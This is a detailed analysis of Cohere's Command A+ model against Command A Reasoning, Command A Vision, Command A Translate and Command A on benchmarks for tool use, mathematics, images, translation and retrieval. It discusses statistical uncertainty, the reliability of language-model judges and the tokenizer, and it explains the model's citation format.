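| τ²-Bench Telecom | 15.2% | 37% | 85% | 81% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 0.8% | 3% | 25% | 25% |
| AIME 2025 | 13% | 57% | 90% | none |

Outside testing therefore supports Cohere's agentic scores for Command A+, but the 37% and 3% for Command A Reasoning come only from Cohere. A company has some incentive to test its old model less carefully than its new one. Still, the old scores are plausible because they are somewhat higher than those of the weaker model that Command A Reasoning came from. The gain on τ²-Bench would disappear only if Cohere had understated the old model's score by more than 40 points.

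The gap between 85% and 81% is small enough to be chance. With 114 tasks, a score of 85% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the gap amounts to four or five tasks. The model that plays the customer can also affect the score. Cohere says it used the standard settings of Barres and colleagues, who used GPT-4.1. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on a method for training language models, uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 instead and reports an average over shop, airline and telecom tasks. Two scores labelled "τ²-Bench" may therefore measure different things.

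Cohere also reported gains in following instructions and writing code, which it tested with IFBench and SciCode. IFBench checks whether an answer meets precise requirements, such as using a word a certain number of times. A program can verify all 58 types of requirement. Cohere gave the model 294 prompts, five times each, and scored the answers in "loose" mode, which allows extras such as an introductory line. SciCode has 65 test problems from scientific research, split into 288 smaller programming problems. Cohere gave the model background notes written by scientists, so the test depends more on programming and less on recalling the science.

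In independent tests, Command A+ scored 74% on IFBench and 38% or 39% on SciCode, depending on the listing. The original Command A scored 28.1% on SciCode, so the gain was about ten points over 14 months, much smaller than the gains on τ²-Bench and AIME. Artificial Analysis found that Command A+ trailed comparable models on coding and scientific reasoning.

### Thirty questions, ten times each

AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The rise from 57% to 90% is equivalent to solving 27 questions instead of 17. Cohere asked each question ten times and averaged the 300 results.

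Repeating the questions helps because the model can answer the same one differently. In its model card, *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, Cohere recommends a setting that makes the model choose partly at random among likely next tokens. Ten attempts give a better estimate of how often the model solves these 30 questions. They are less useful for predicting how it would do on next year's exam, because they still cover only 30 different questions.

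The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, depends on how similar the ten attempts at each question are:

SE = √[ p(1 − p)/n × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) ]

Here p is the score, n is the number of questions (30), and k is the number of attempts at each (10). The similarity, ρ, usually lies between 0 and 1. If every question is equally hard for the model, ρ is 0 and the 300 attempts count as 300 separate pieces of evidence. If the model gets each question right every time or wrong every time, ρ is 1 and the repeated attempts add no information.

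For the 90% score, the standard error is 1.7 points when ρ is 0 and 5.5 points when ρ is 1. For the 57% score, the corresponding errors are 2.9 and 9.0 points. The true values lie between these extremes, because some contest problems are much harder than others but few models are perfectly consistent.

Even the larger errors are too small to explain the gain of 33 points. They would give the difference between the two scores a standard error of √(5.5² + 9.0²), or about 11 points, which is a third of the gain. This calculation also treats the two scores as unrelated, but both models answered the same questions, which usually makes a comparison more precise.

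The formula does not account for whether a model was trained on the questions. The contest took place in February 2025, before the knowledge cutoff of Command A+, and Cohere kept collecting some data until April 2026. Solutions were online throughout that time. Command A Reasoning, released six months after the contest, could have had the same problem, but Command A+ had more opportunity to learn the answers. There is no direct evidence that it did.

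Command A+ may also have benefited from its output limit, which is twice that of Command A Reasoning. Cohere has not said how many tokens it allowed either model on this test or how often Command A Reasoning ran out.

### The three North tests

Public benchmarks are only a rough guide to office work, and Cohere also compared the two models on three kinds of task inside North. In the first, the model answers questions about a company's files, which it reaches through MCP, a standard way of connecting models to other software. In the second, it analyzes data in uploaded spreadsheets. The third tests memory with a question that depends on something from an earlier session.

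Cohere reported that accuracy on the file questions improved by 20% and the quality of spreadsheet analysis by 32%. It did not give both the old and new scores for these results, so they could be relative gains or gains in percentage points, which are very different. The memory score rose from 39% to 54%.

The final scores of Command A+ help to narrow this down. It scored 65% on the file questions, according to LLM Stats' *Cohere Agentic Question Answering*, and 45% on the spreadsheets, according to LLM Stats' *Cohere Data Analysis*. The earlier scores can be worked out for each reading:

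| North test | Command A+ | Command A Reasoning if the gain is relative | Command A Reasoning if the gain is in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about files (up 20%) | 65% | 54% | 45% |
| Spreadsheet analysis (up 32%) | 45% | 34% | 13% |
| Memory | 54% | 39% (given by Cohere) | 39% (given by Cohere) |

The relative reading is more likely because it is the normal meaning of "improved by 20%". It also makes both gains about 11 points, close to the 15 points for memory. If the gains were in points, Command A+ would have more than tripled the old spreadsheet score, and Cohere would probably have advertised that. On the relative reading, the gains are solid but much smaller than the one on τ²-Bench, and Command A+ would still get more than half of the spreadsheet work wrong.

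The scoring method also adds uncertainty. τ²-Bench Telecom uses code to check whether the simulated phone works, while the North tests use another language model to score the answers. A language model is cheap to run and can score open-ended work such as a spreadsheet analysis, which has no single correct form. But it may give higher scores to answers that are longer, more confidently worded or similar in style to its own, and it can mark a wrong answer as correct if it sounds plausible.

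Suppose two models each answer half of the questions correctly, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct answers. The judge also accepts 10% of the older model's wrong answers and 30% of the newer model's, because the newer model writes more convincingly. The older model then scores 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 10% = 52.5%, and the newer one scores 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 30% = 62.5%. The newer model appears ten points better, although it is no more accurate. This gap is nearly as large as the likely gains on files and spreadsheets.

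A judge's errors can also make a real gain look smaller. If the judge wrongly accepted 10% of the bad answers from both models and correctly accepted 95% of the good ones, a true gain of 10 points would appear as 8.5. It is unknown whether errors raised or lowered the measured gain in Cohere's tests. Cohere did not name the judge, give the number of questions, or report how often the judge agreed with people. The risk of bias would be greater if the judge were one of the Cohere models that generated training data for Command A+, since Command A+ may have learned the judge's style.

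Cohere used stronger evidence in 2025, when it compared Command A Reasoning with Command A in North. It wrote 112 workplace questions and had six people rate each answer for qualities such as correctness and speed. It has not published a similar human comparison for Command A+. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the North tests. LLM Stats lists only one model on the spreadsheet test, and Cohere supplied that score.

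### What the gains say about merging

Together, the results are good evidence that Command A+ is better than Command A Reasoning at calling tools and solving mathematics problems. Although Cohere presented them under the heading "Command, consolidated", next to a table of the abilities it had brought into one model, the comparison cannot show that bringing those abilities together caused the gains.

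Too much else changed between the two models, including their size, architecture, tokenizer and training data. Cohere also had nine more months to improve its training methods and learn from customers who used North. Any of these could have raised the scores of a model that only handled text.

Cohere's scores had already risen a lot without a merger of this kind. When Cohere trained Command A to reason and use tools, it produced a specialist model, Command A Reasoning, with the same size and dense design. The score on AIME 2025 rose from 13% to 57%, and the score on τ²-Bench from 15% to 37%, though the exact gains are uncertain because the figures come from different testers. Other companies have also improved quickly on the telecom tasks, where the best models now score about 99%, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*.

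Merging could still have helped. If mathematics and general reasoning share experts, as Salomone and colleagues suggest, training on one might improve the other, and learning to read figures from a chart might help a model work with spreadsheets. But they tested only the finished model, so we cannot tell from their results whether the skills helped or hindered one another during training. There is also reason to expect some harm, because when Cohere averaged its six expert models into Command A, the result was on average slightly worse than the best expert in each subject.

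A direct test would need two new models with the same design and the same training in reasoning and tool use, only one of which would also learn from images and a large amount of translation. If the broader model did better on τ²-Bench and AIME, the extra skills would account for some of the improvement. If it did worse, the difference would be the performance lost by combining the skills in one model. Training a model of this size twice is expensive, but Cohere could run the experiment on smaller models. It has not published such a comparison.

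The cause may not matter much to a customer who already runs Command A Reasoning. Even if the merger hurt reasoning and tool use, Command A+ still scored well above the older model on the tests Cohere reported. A company that never needs images or translation might instead ask whether a text-only model built with the same methods in 2026 would have been even better.

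## Images and documents: compared with Command A Vision

Command A Vision was Cohere's first commercial model that could read images. Cohere promoted it for slides, diagrams, PDFs and photographs. In an early trial, an Oracle division that serves the construction industry used it on invoices and drawings.

Unlike Command A Vision, Command A+ can call tools. It also covers more languages than Vision's six and scores higher on three tests of image understanding. Those tests use charts, diagrams and exam questions, which look quite different from most of the paperwork that companies scan.

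### How a page becomes tokens

Command A Vision has three parts, which Cohere described when it released the weights. A vision encoder called SigLIP2 turns small patches of an image into vectors. A connector, a small neural network, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for text tokens. The language model, based on Command A, then processes them together with the user's question.

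The encoder works on squares of 512 by 512 pixels, so the software cuts a larger image into as many as 12 tiles. It also shrinks the whole image into one extra tile, a thumbnail that shows the overall layout. The encoder divides each tile into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. The connector joins neighbouring patches in groups of four, leaving 256 tokens per tile:

tokens per image = 256 × (number of tiles + 1)

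An A4 invoice scanned at 300 dots per inch measures about 2,480 by 3,508 pixels. Cohere's hosted service shrinks large images to fit within 1,536 by 2,048 pixels, according to Cohere's guide to image inputs. The invoice becomes about 1,448 by 2,048 pixels and fills 12 tiles, so it takes 256 × 13 = 3,328 tokens. At the new resolution of about 175 pixels per inch, a line of 8-point type is about 19 pixels tall, slightly more than one patch.

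Developers can save tokens by choosing "low" detail, which shrinks the page to a single tile of 256 tokens. At that size, the same line of print is about 5 pixels tall, too small for anyone to read. Cohere's rule of thumb is that if a person has trouble reading the text in an image, the model will too. The token count may also depend on where the customer runs the model. Oracle lists about 1,610 tokens for one 512-by-512 image, more than six times Cohere's figure, and does not explain the difference.

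Cohere trained Command A Vision in three stages. It first trained only the connector, leaving the encoder and the language model unchanged. It then trained all three parts on tasks with images and merged several expert models, much as it had done for Command A. Finally, it applied reinforcement learning. Command A Vision was therefore already a merged model. Cohere claimed only that it preserved "many" of Command A's text abilities.

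### Image handling in Command A+

Cohere has published much less about how Command A+ handles images. Its model card says the model accepts images but does not describe a vision encoder, a tile size or any image training.

Cohere Labs tags the released files of Command A+ "cohere2_vision", the name of the software that runs Command A Vision. In vLLM's version, this software combines a SigLIP encoder, a connector that groups patches, and whichever language model the settings name. Command A+ therefore probably has the same three-part design, with the new MoE model in place of Command A. If so, image tokens pass through the same routers and routed experts as words. Salomone and colleagues mapped those experts with text only, so it is unknown whether some of them specialize in images.

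The tag does not show the encoder's size, the number of tiles or whether Cohere reused the encoder from Command A Vision. If Cohere reused it unchanged, Command A+ is less likely to capture more detail than its predecessor.

After the release, a user noticed that the settings for preparing images differed between the 16-bit version of Command A+ and the two smaller versions. Cohere Labs then made them match. It is unclear whether the difference affected anyone's results.

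It is also unclear whether customers can use images in North. Cohere's image guide says North does not currently offer vision, but the guide's examples still use Command A Vision, so it may predate Command A+.

### What the four tests ask

MMMU contains questions from college exams and textbooks in subjects such as medicine, engineering, business and art. A question might show a circuit diagram and ask for the current through one part, so the model has to know some physics as well as read the diagram. MMMU-Pro is a harder version that leaves out questions models could answer without the image, offers up to ten answer choices instead of four, and puts some questions inside the image. MathVista tests mathematics with geometry figures, graphs and other pictures.

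CharXiv requires less specialist knowledge. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) collected 2,323 charts from scientific papers and had graduate students write or adapt one reasoning question for each. Each question has a short, definite answer that depends only on the chart. CharXiv also includes simpler descriptive questions, such as what an axis is labeled, but Cohere reports its gain on the reasoning questions.

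Suppose a chart has two panels, each with three coloured lines that show how the accuracy of methods A, B and C changes with more training data. A question of the CharXiv kind would be: "In the right panel, which method improves the most between 100 and 1,000 examples?" The model has to find the right panel, match the colours to the legend and read six points:

| Method | Accuracy at 100 examples | Accuracy at 1,000 examples | Improvement |
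|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 71% | 9 points |
| B | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| C | 68% | 74% | 6 points |

The answer is B. A model that confuses the colours of A and B will get it wrong even if it subtracts correctly, and one that reads every point correctly may still choose C because C has the highest line. CharXiv marks both answers wrong, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether a model misread the chart or reasoned incorrectly.

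CharXiv is also much harder than some older chart tests. Command A Vision scored 90.9% on ChartQA, whose charts come from only four websites, but 46.9% on CharXiv's reasoning questions. Wang and colleagues showed that the older tests could be misleading. When they wrote new questions about the same charts, one model's accuracy fell from 63% to 29%.

### The gains

Cohere reported these scores when it released Command A+:

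| Test | Command A Vision | Command A+ | Gain in points | Reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 65.3% | 75.1% | 9.8 | 28% |
| MathVista | 73.5% | 80.6% | 7.1 | 27% |
| CharXiv (reasoning) | 46.9% | 52.7% | 5.8 | 11% |
| MMMU-Pro | none given | 63% | unknown | unknown |

The three gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The public question sets for these tests have 900 to 1,000 questions each. If Cohere used those sets, the standard error of each gain is about 2 points.

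Artificial Analysis also measured 63% on MMMU-Pro, which makes Cohere's other image scores for Command A+ more believable. There is no matching score for Command A Vision, so this result does not confirm the size of any improvement.

Command A+ improved least on CharXiv, the test closest to office work, where it still gets almost half of the reasoning questions wrong. Wang and colleagues found that people answered 80.5% of these questions correctly, so Command A+ closed only about a sixth of the gap between Command A Vision and human performance.

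### Better sight or better reasoning?

Command A+ could have improved because it recognizes what is in images more accurately or because it reasons in writing before it answers. Cohere links the gains on CharXiv to the model's new ability to reason about images. The improvement could also come from broader knowledge, since Command A+ is larger and has a later knowledge cutoff. Broader knowledge would help most on MMMU, where Command A+ gained the most, and least on CharXiv.

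Testing Command A+ with thinking switched off would help to separate these causes. If S is its CharXiv score without thinking, and Cohere measured the 52.7% with thinking on, the gain splits into two parts:

52.7 − 46.9 = (S − 46.9) + (52.7 − S)

The first part comes from better vision, more knowledge and other changes to the model, and the second from written reasoning. Written reasoning would account for 4.7 of the 5.8 points if S were 48, but only 0.7 if S were 52. Cohere has not reported S for any of the tests.

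On MMMU, Cohere had already asked Command A Vision to write out its steps. Its July 2025 table labels the 65.3% score "CoT", short for chain of thought. The 9.8-point gain is therefore the difference between a model trained to reason at length and one that was only instructed to do so. A fair test without thinking would give Command A+ the same instruction.

Testers would also have to check that thinking was off. A user who disabled it in vLLM reported on the Cohere Labs page that the model still wrote out its reasoning after the marker that closed the prompt's empty thinking section. This was a single published example, a question about price-to-earnings ratios, but the same fault in an image test would make S too high.

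Another experiment would replace each chart with a table of its numbers. Both models would then have the same information, so differences in how well they read charts could not explain any remaining gap. Tests that only require reading the text in an image would instead measure image reading with little need for reasoning. On two such tests, the thinking and non-thinking versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models score almost the same.

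The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also shows that image scores can rise without better visual perception. Alibaba trained the language part of its smaller models on text from a stronger model, with no images, and the models' reasoning about images improved significantly. Cohere's improvements in text reasoning could have had the same effect.

The available evidence weakly suggests that Command A+ improved on Command A Vision more through better reasoning and knowledge than through better image perception. On AIME 2025, it scored 77 points higher than the original Command A, from which Cohere built Command A Vision, but on CharXiv it gained less than 6 points over Command A Vision. Misread charts may still cause many of the errors, which would explain the small gain. However, many chart questions need only a few steps, so extra reasoning may not help much even when the model reads the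 chart correctly.

### Long scans, tables and handwriting

Cohere reported "broad gains across document understanding tasks", but its written account of the results does not mention the document tests it used in 2025. Command A Vision scored 95.9% on DocVQA, which asks questions about scanned pages, 86.9% on OCRBench, which tests text recognition, and 82.9% on InfoVQA, which asks questions about infographics. Customers who rely on Command A Vision to read forms need to know whether Command A+ at least matches these scores. Results on MMMU and CharXiv don't show this, because a model can get better at physics problems while getting worse at reading faint type.

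Command A+ is also limited in how many pages it can read at once. If it uses the same tiles as Command A Vision, its 128,000-token window holds at most 38 full-detail pages, with almost no room for anything else. Cohere's hosted service allows 20 images per request, so a 60-page scanned contract needs at least three requests, and the model could miss a connection between a definition on page 4 and a clause on page 55. A company that runs the model on its own machines can avoid the 20-image limit, since the vLLM software sets no maximum, but the pages must still fit in the context window.

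A chart question has one short answer, but a company that copies a table into its accounts needs every cell to be right. If a model reads each cell correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will copy a 50-cell table without mistakes only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Cohere has not published a score for copying whole tables with Command A+, or a separate score for handwriting.

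No independent test of Command A+ on long scans, tables or handwriting appears to have been published as of early December 2026. *SynthDocBench* (2026) tests other models on long visual documents, and its results suggest that a single model that reads page images is not always the best choice. In one comparison, a text-only system using text extracted by recognition software answered 79.8% of the complex multi-step questions, against 36.0% for a model given the page images. On charts, however, the text-only system scored 29.7% and the image model 45.7%.

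The older method of extracting text with a recognition program and passing it to a language model may therefore still suit long contracts, though it works badly for charts. Command A+ can also serve as that language model, so a customer could give it extracted text for some documents and images for others. Cohere later released a separate document model, Cohere Parse.

The scanned Arabic invoice remains a difficult case. Command A+ can in principle process it alone, but Cohere's image guide warns that performance may vary on text in non-Latin scripts, and Cohere has not published a score for reading Arabic in images. Before using the model to pay suppliers, a company would have to test it on its own invoices and compare the names, amounts and order numbers with a human transcription.

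## Languages and translation: compared with Command A Translate

Cohere built Command A Translate for a single job, in 23 languages. Command A+ covers 48, and translation is only one of its skills.

When Cohere launched Command A+ in May 2026, it did not compare the model's translations with those of Command A Translate. Its researchers did so that September in *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), as part of their work on a newer model. Command A+ was slightly better in most of the shared languages with available scores, and much better in most of the languages new to Command A+.

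### How Cohere trained the specialist

Command A was already a good translator, which made it hard to improve. In a random sample of 100,000 documents, Cohere rated the human translation above Command A's in only 8.2% of cases, and the other documents were of little use for training. Cohere therefore used a program that estimates translation difficulty to select the 100,000 hardest documents. The human translation was better in 20.1% of these.

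The final training set had 126,000 documents that the human translator had translated better than Command A. Cohere used them for direct preference optimization, a method that makes the better of two answers more likely and the worse one less likely. The better answer was the human translation, and the worse one was Command A's own attempt. The set had more examples for languages in which Command A was weak and fewer for strong ones such as German and Spanish.

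Cohere claimed in August 2025 that Command A Translate outperformed GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Google Translate and DeepL Pro (Hemmadi, *Cohere releases new AI translation model*, 2025). Its main evidence was WMT24++, a public test in which models translate 998 short passages from English. A program called xCOMET-XL scored the translations. Command A Translate averaged 83.9 across its languages, ahead of DeepSeek-V3 (82.9), Google Translate (82.6), GPT-5 (82.3) and DeepL Pro (81.6). Cohere wrote that its model led in every language except Hebrew and Hindi, but according to Cohere's own results, it also trailed narrowly in Japanese and Chinese.

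Command A Translate lost its lead on WMT25, a newer test that came out after Cohere had finished training the model. Cohere scored this test with a different program, MetricX, on which scores closer to zero are better. Command A Translate scored −6.3, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (−5.6), GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 (both −5.7) and Google Translate (−6.2), but ahead of DeepL Pro (−7.1). Because both the texts and the scoring program changed, it is unclear which change explains the lost lead.

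Cohere had no outside human evaluation of Command A Translate itself. A related system, which added a second model and several editing steps, placed between 4th and 11th of about 40 entrants in the human evaluation at WMT25, depending on the language. Cohere said in an announcement quoted by Slator that the language-services company RWS had "confirmed" Command A Translate's strong performance. RWS later partnered with Cohere to develop North Small Translate.

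### Twenty-five new languages

Command A+ keeps all 23 languages of the earlier model and adds these:

| Group | Languages added |
|---|---|
| Official EU languages (13) | Bulgarian, Croatian, Danish, Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian, Irish, Latvian, Lithuanian, Maltese, Slovak, Slovenian, Swedish |
| Other European languages (4) | Catalan, Icelandic, Norwegian, Serbian |
| Asian languages (8) | Bengali, Filipino, Malay, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu, Thai, Urdu |

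The earlier models covered 11 of the EU's 24 official languages, and Command A+ covers all 24. This makes the model easier to sell to European governments, which often have to publish in their own language.

Command A+ is probably much better at some of the new languages than others. Kocmi and colleagues list the pre-training languages of North Small Translate, which has the same foundation as Command A+. Twelve of the 25 new languages are on that list, including Danish, Swedish, Thai and Urdu. The other 13, including Estonian, Hungarian, Irish and Maltese, were added only in later training, which uses far less text. If Command A+ was trained the same way, ten of its 13 new EU languages were added late.

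### Fewer tokens for the same sentence

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list. Developers build the list from sample text and give common sequences of letters their own tokens. A common English word usually takes one token, but a word in a language that was rare in the sample may take four or five, so the same message takes more tokens in that language. It then costs more on hosted services, which usually charge by the token, and takes more computation on a customer's own machines, because the model does a round of calculation for each token it writes.

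For the new tokenizer in Command A+, Cohere reports an efficiency gain over the previous one of 20% for Arabic, 18% for Japanese and 16% for Korean. The table applies these figures to an answer that used to take 1,000 tokens, with an invented price of $10 per million tokens and an invented speed of 50 tokens per second:

| Language | Tokens now | Cost of a million answers (before: $10,000) | Time per answer (before: 20 seconds) |
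|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 800 | $8,000 | 16.0 seconds |
| Japanese | 820 | $8,200 | 16.4 seconds |
| Korean | 840 | $8,400 | 16.8 seconds |

The figure of 800 tokens for the Arabic answer is based on taking a 20% gain to mean 20% fewer tokens. If Cohere meant that each token holds 20% more text, the answer would take 833 tokens.

Command A+ accepts up to 128K tokens of input, 16 times the 8K limit of Command A Translate, and each of its Arabic tokens holds about 25% more text than with the old tokenizer. If Command A Translate used the old tokenizer, Command A+ can take in about 20 times as much Arabic at once.

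Reasoning can easily use more tokens than the new tokenizer saves. If Command A+ writes 500 tokens of reasoning before an 800-token Arabic translation, it produces 1,300 tokens, more than the 1,000 that a direct translation took with the old tokenizer.

### What Cohere compared at launch

Cohere's launch post for Command A+ reported gains in translation and multilingual reasoning, but its chart compared the model only with Command A Reasoning. The post mentioned Command A Translate in a table of features and in a footnote. PulseAugur's *Cohere's Command A+ model shows major gains in machine translation* collected Cohere's posts on X, which added comparisons with Google Translate and with models from Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers could not tell from these posts whether Command A+ translated better than Command A Translate, the specialist model it was supposed to absorb.

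Even the comparison with Command A Reasoning is hard to interpret, because the difference in translation scores reflects both better translation and wider language coverage. Each score is an average over 50 language varieties on WMT24++. These cover 47 languages besides English, with two varieties each of Arabic, Portuguese and Chinese (Brazilian and European Portuguese, for example). Half of the varieties belong to the 25 new languages, which Command A Reasoning does not officially support.

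WMT24++ also doesn't include Irish or Maltese, so Cohere created its own translations for them. It has not said whether professional translators wrote or checked these translations. If a reference translation contains mistakes, a metric that relies on it can give a correct translation a lower score.

The other multilingual test, MT-AIME, measures mathematics rather than translation. Cohere used Command A Translate to translate the 30 AIME 2025 questions into Arabic, Japanese and Korean, all of which were among the original 23 languages. An unnoticed translation error, such as "exactly three" for "at least three", can make the official answer wrong. Both models answered the same translated questions, so the comparison between them is still useful, but their scores may understate how well they do mathematics in those languages.

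### What an automatic metric can miss

xCOMET-XL is itself a language model. It has 3.5 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on people's ratings of translations. It is quick and cheap, but a high score does not mean that a translation is safe to use.

If a contract requires payment within 15 days, a translation that says 50 days may still get a high score from a metric, because it may be fluent and match the human version in every other word. A person who relied on it could miss the deadline by weeks. Metrics that score each passage separately also can't detect that a translation calls the same party "the licensee" on one page and "the user" on another.

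Kocmi and colleagues checked several metrics against human ratings of 24,000 translated passages in ten languages. They measured how often each metric matched the human verdict on which of two translations was better, or whether they were equal. xCOMET-XL matched 44.9% of the time, barely more than the 43.7% for spBLEU, which counts the word fragments that a translation shares with a human one. A large language model used as a judge matched about 51% of the time. With three possible verdicts, random guessing would not score 50%, but even the best metric often differed from the human verdict.

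The test texts have also become too easy. Human reviewers checked one strong system's translations into nine major languages. They found a major error in 15.8% of the passages from WMT24, the source of WMT24++, and 24.0% of those from the newer WMT26. For French, the WMT24 rate was only 7.6%. Kocmi and colleagues argue that when major errors are this rare, differences in xCOMET scores depend more on which words the metric scores higher.

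The gap between Google Translate and Command A+ varies with the test and metric. Google Translate scores 80.8 against Command A+'s 81.0 on WMT24++ with xCOMET-XL, but 68.2 against 76.5 on WMT26 with a language model as the judge.

### The direct comparison

Kocmi and colleagues used WMT26 as their main test because its texts came out after they had finished building their own model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored each translation from 0 to 100, once for fluency and once for how fully it conveyed the meaning, and the researchers averaged the two. They let Command A+ reason before it translated. They also ran four smaller tests:

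| Test | Command A Translate | Command A+ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT26, scored by a language model | 70.0 | 76.5 | +6.5 |
| WMT24++, scored by xCOMET-XL | 76.9 | 81.0 | +4.1 |
| Using the terms in a supplied glossary | 56.9 | 68.7 | +11.8 |
| One long document | 0.0 | 30.5 | +30.5 |
| Text inside JSON or HTML code | 79.5 | 73.7 | −5.8 |

The first two rows understate how well Command A Translate did its intended job, because they include languages it never supported. For the same reason, its WMT24++ score is 76.9 here but was 83.9 in 2025, when Cohere averaged only the supported languages. Comparing the old 83.9 with Command A+'s 81.0 would wrongly suggest that translation had got worse.

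The WMT26 scores for single languages give a fairer picture:

| Language | Command A Translate | Command A+ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supported by both** | | | |
| French | 84.2 | 85.5 | +1.3 |
| German | 83.4 | 84.5 | +1.1 |
| Hindi | 77.2 | 79.4 | +2.2 |
| Japanese | 79.2 | 79.4 | +0.2 |
| Dutch | 82.9 | 82.9 | 0.0 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 81.7 | 71.8 | −9.9 |
| **New in Command A+** | | | |
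| Finnish | 62.1 | 78.2 | +16.1 |
| Bulgarian | 59.7 | 75.4 | +15.7 |
| Bengali | 63.7 | 79.3 | +15.6 |
| Estonian | 51.1 | 65.9 | +14.8 |
| Icelandic | 42.1 | 53.7 | +11.6 |
| Hungarian | 68.9 | 70.3 | +1.4 |

Greek, Hebrew and Italian follow the same pattern as French and German, with gains of two points or less. Differences this small may be partly due to chance. Command A+ roughly matches Command A Translate in these languages. Kocmi told Slator in 2025 that Cohere was aiming for this. Most of the overall gain of 6.5 points comes from the new languages.

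Command A+ lost most clearly to Command A Translate in Egyptian Arabic, and it also did worse in European Portuguese and Indonesian. The researchers do not explain the Egyptian Arabic result, but they had told the judge to penalize the wrong dialect severely, so Command A+ may have lost because it used standard Arabic. The result is surprising because Cohere's related system had done badly in Egyptian Arabic at WMT25, which Cohere attributed to training it to translate only standard Arabic. Arabic is also the only language for which Salomone and colleagues found a clear group of experts in Command A+, so such a group evidently does not guarantee good translation into a dialect.

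For some customers, the kind of document matters more than the language. Command A+ is worse than its predecessor at translating websites, which requires changing the words while leaving the surrounding code intact. It is better at using a company's own glossary, but it still missed almost a third of the required terms.

The long document had about 9,900 words, too long for Command A Translate's 8K input, which probably explains its score of zero. Command A+ could take in the whole text but scored only 30.5, far below its average of 81.0 on short passages with the same metric. The texts differ, and this was only one document, but a company with long contracts may still get better translations by splitting the contracts up.

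Cohere ran all these tests, and Kocmi is an organizer of the WMT competition, as the paper discloses. But Cohere wrote the paper to present a newer model, so it had little reason to favour either of its two older ones. The judge also came from a different company. The scores for smaller languages are less certain, because Kocmi and colleagues found during training that a language model was a weak judge of some of them.

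Official support for a language is a poor guide to how well Command A+ translates it. The model scored only 53.7 in Icelandic, an officially supported language, but 73.4 in Albanian, which is not on its list. The judge's instructions describe a fluency score between 41 and 60 as "usable only after substantial revision". As of early December 2026, no outside organization appears to have published a test of Command A+ in the 25 new languages, so a public office that wants to use it for Maltese or Latvian would need its own translators to check the results.

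## Retrieval, citations and admitting ignorance: compared with Command A

Command A was the general-purpose model of the family, but Cohere worked particularly on its ability to answer questions from a company's own documents. This was the model's main selling point apart from its low hardware needs, and Cohere called its performance "best-in-class".

Cohere says that Command A+ is even better at retrieval than Command A, but it has not published a retrieval benchmark to support this. The best-known related outside result comes from AA-Omniscience, which tests whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. At release, Command A+ came first on one of the test's measures, mostly by declining to answer.

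### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A language model can't learn a company's leave policy from public web pages, and it has little information about anything after its training cutoff, which for Command A+ is April 2025. Retraining the model whenever a policy changes would cost far too much. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead gives the model the relevant text when someone asks a question.

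Suppose an employee in Madrid asks how much parental leave she can take. The model writes a search query, such as "parental leave Madrid office". A search system compares the query with passages from the company's files and returns the closest matches. Many of these systems turn the query and the passages into vectors, so they can find a passage about "time off after a birth" even though it shares no words with the query. The model reads the returned passages, and can search again if they are not enough, before writing an answer based on what it found.

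When the policy changes, the company only has to replace the document. Cohere's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)* says the method minimizes hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Retrieval can't eliminate them, because the search may return the wrong passage or the model may misread the right one.

Cohere trained Command A to use search like any other tool. Its annotators worked on examples in which the model decides which tool to use, calls it, reads the output and then answers, citing what it found. Other annotators then reviewed these examples several times.

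### Command A's results in 2025

In its technical report, Cohere compared Command A with two leading models of the time on five public tests. In DROP and HotPotQA, the model receives the documents along with the question. In Bamboogle and StrategyQA, it has to search for documents, sometimes several times. ChatRAGBench combines ten sets of questions asked during conversations.

| Test | Command A | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 |
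|---|---|---|---|
| ChatRAGBench | 72.9 | 66.6 | 40.3 |
| DROP | 91.1 | 89.5 | 85.7 |
| HotPotQA | 92.1 | 92.1 | 90.1 |
| Bamboogle | 76.0 | 76.0 | 70.4 |
| StrategyQA | 76.7 | 81.2 | 73.8 |

Command A had a clear lead over GPT-4o only on ChatRAGBench. A panel of language models judged the answers, so the small differences on the other tests may not mean much.

Cohere also wrote a test on technical documentation and workplace policies, with passages that could exceed 10,000 tokens. Command A scored 4.73 out of 5 for correctness, level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.72) and well above Cohere's previous large model, Command R+ Refresh (4.25).

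Some of the questions had no answer in the documents. Cohere measured how often each model recognized that a question was answerable, and how often it recognized that one wasn't:

| Model | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Command A | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 92% |
| Command R+ Refresh | 78% | 95% |

Command R+ Refresh was the best of these four models at spotting unanswerable questions, but it also declined to answer more than a fifth of the answerable ones. Command A was slightly less cautious and much more useful.

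### How Command A+ marks its sources

Command A+ can mark which parts of its answer came from which source. Cohere Labs explains the format with the same sales database it used to illustrate Command A Reasoning.

The developer turns citations on with one setting. Numbering starts at zero, so the model's request to the database is tool call 0, and the figures that come back, total sales of 10,000 and 250 units, are result 0.

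The model then writes a sentence with both figures and puts a pair of tags around each. The opening tag is `<co>`. The closing tag has a slash, the same letters and the location of the source, given as the tool call number, a colon and then the result number in square brackets. In this example, the tags for both figures point to call 0, result 0.

One phrase can have several sources. Suppose the user also asks about the next day, and a second call returns sales of 12,000. The model might write that sales rose by 2,000 and cite both calls:

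| Words between the tags | Sources in the closing tag |
|---|---|
| 10000 | Call 0, result 0 |
| 250 | Call 0, result 0 |
| rose by 2,000 | Call 0, result 0, and call 1, result 0 |

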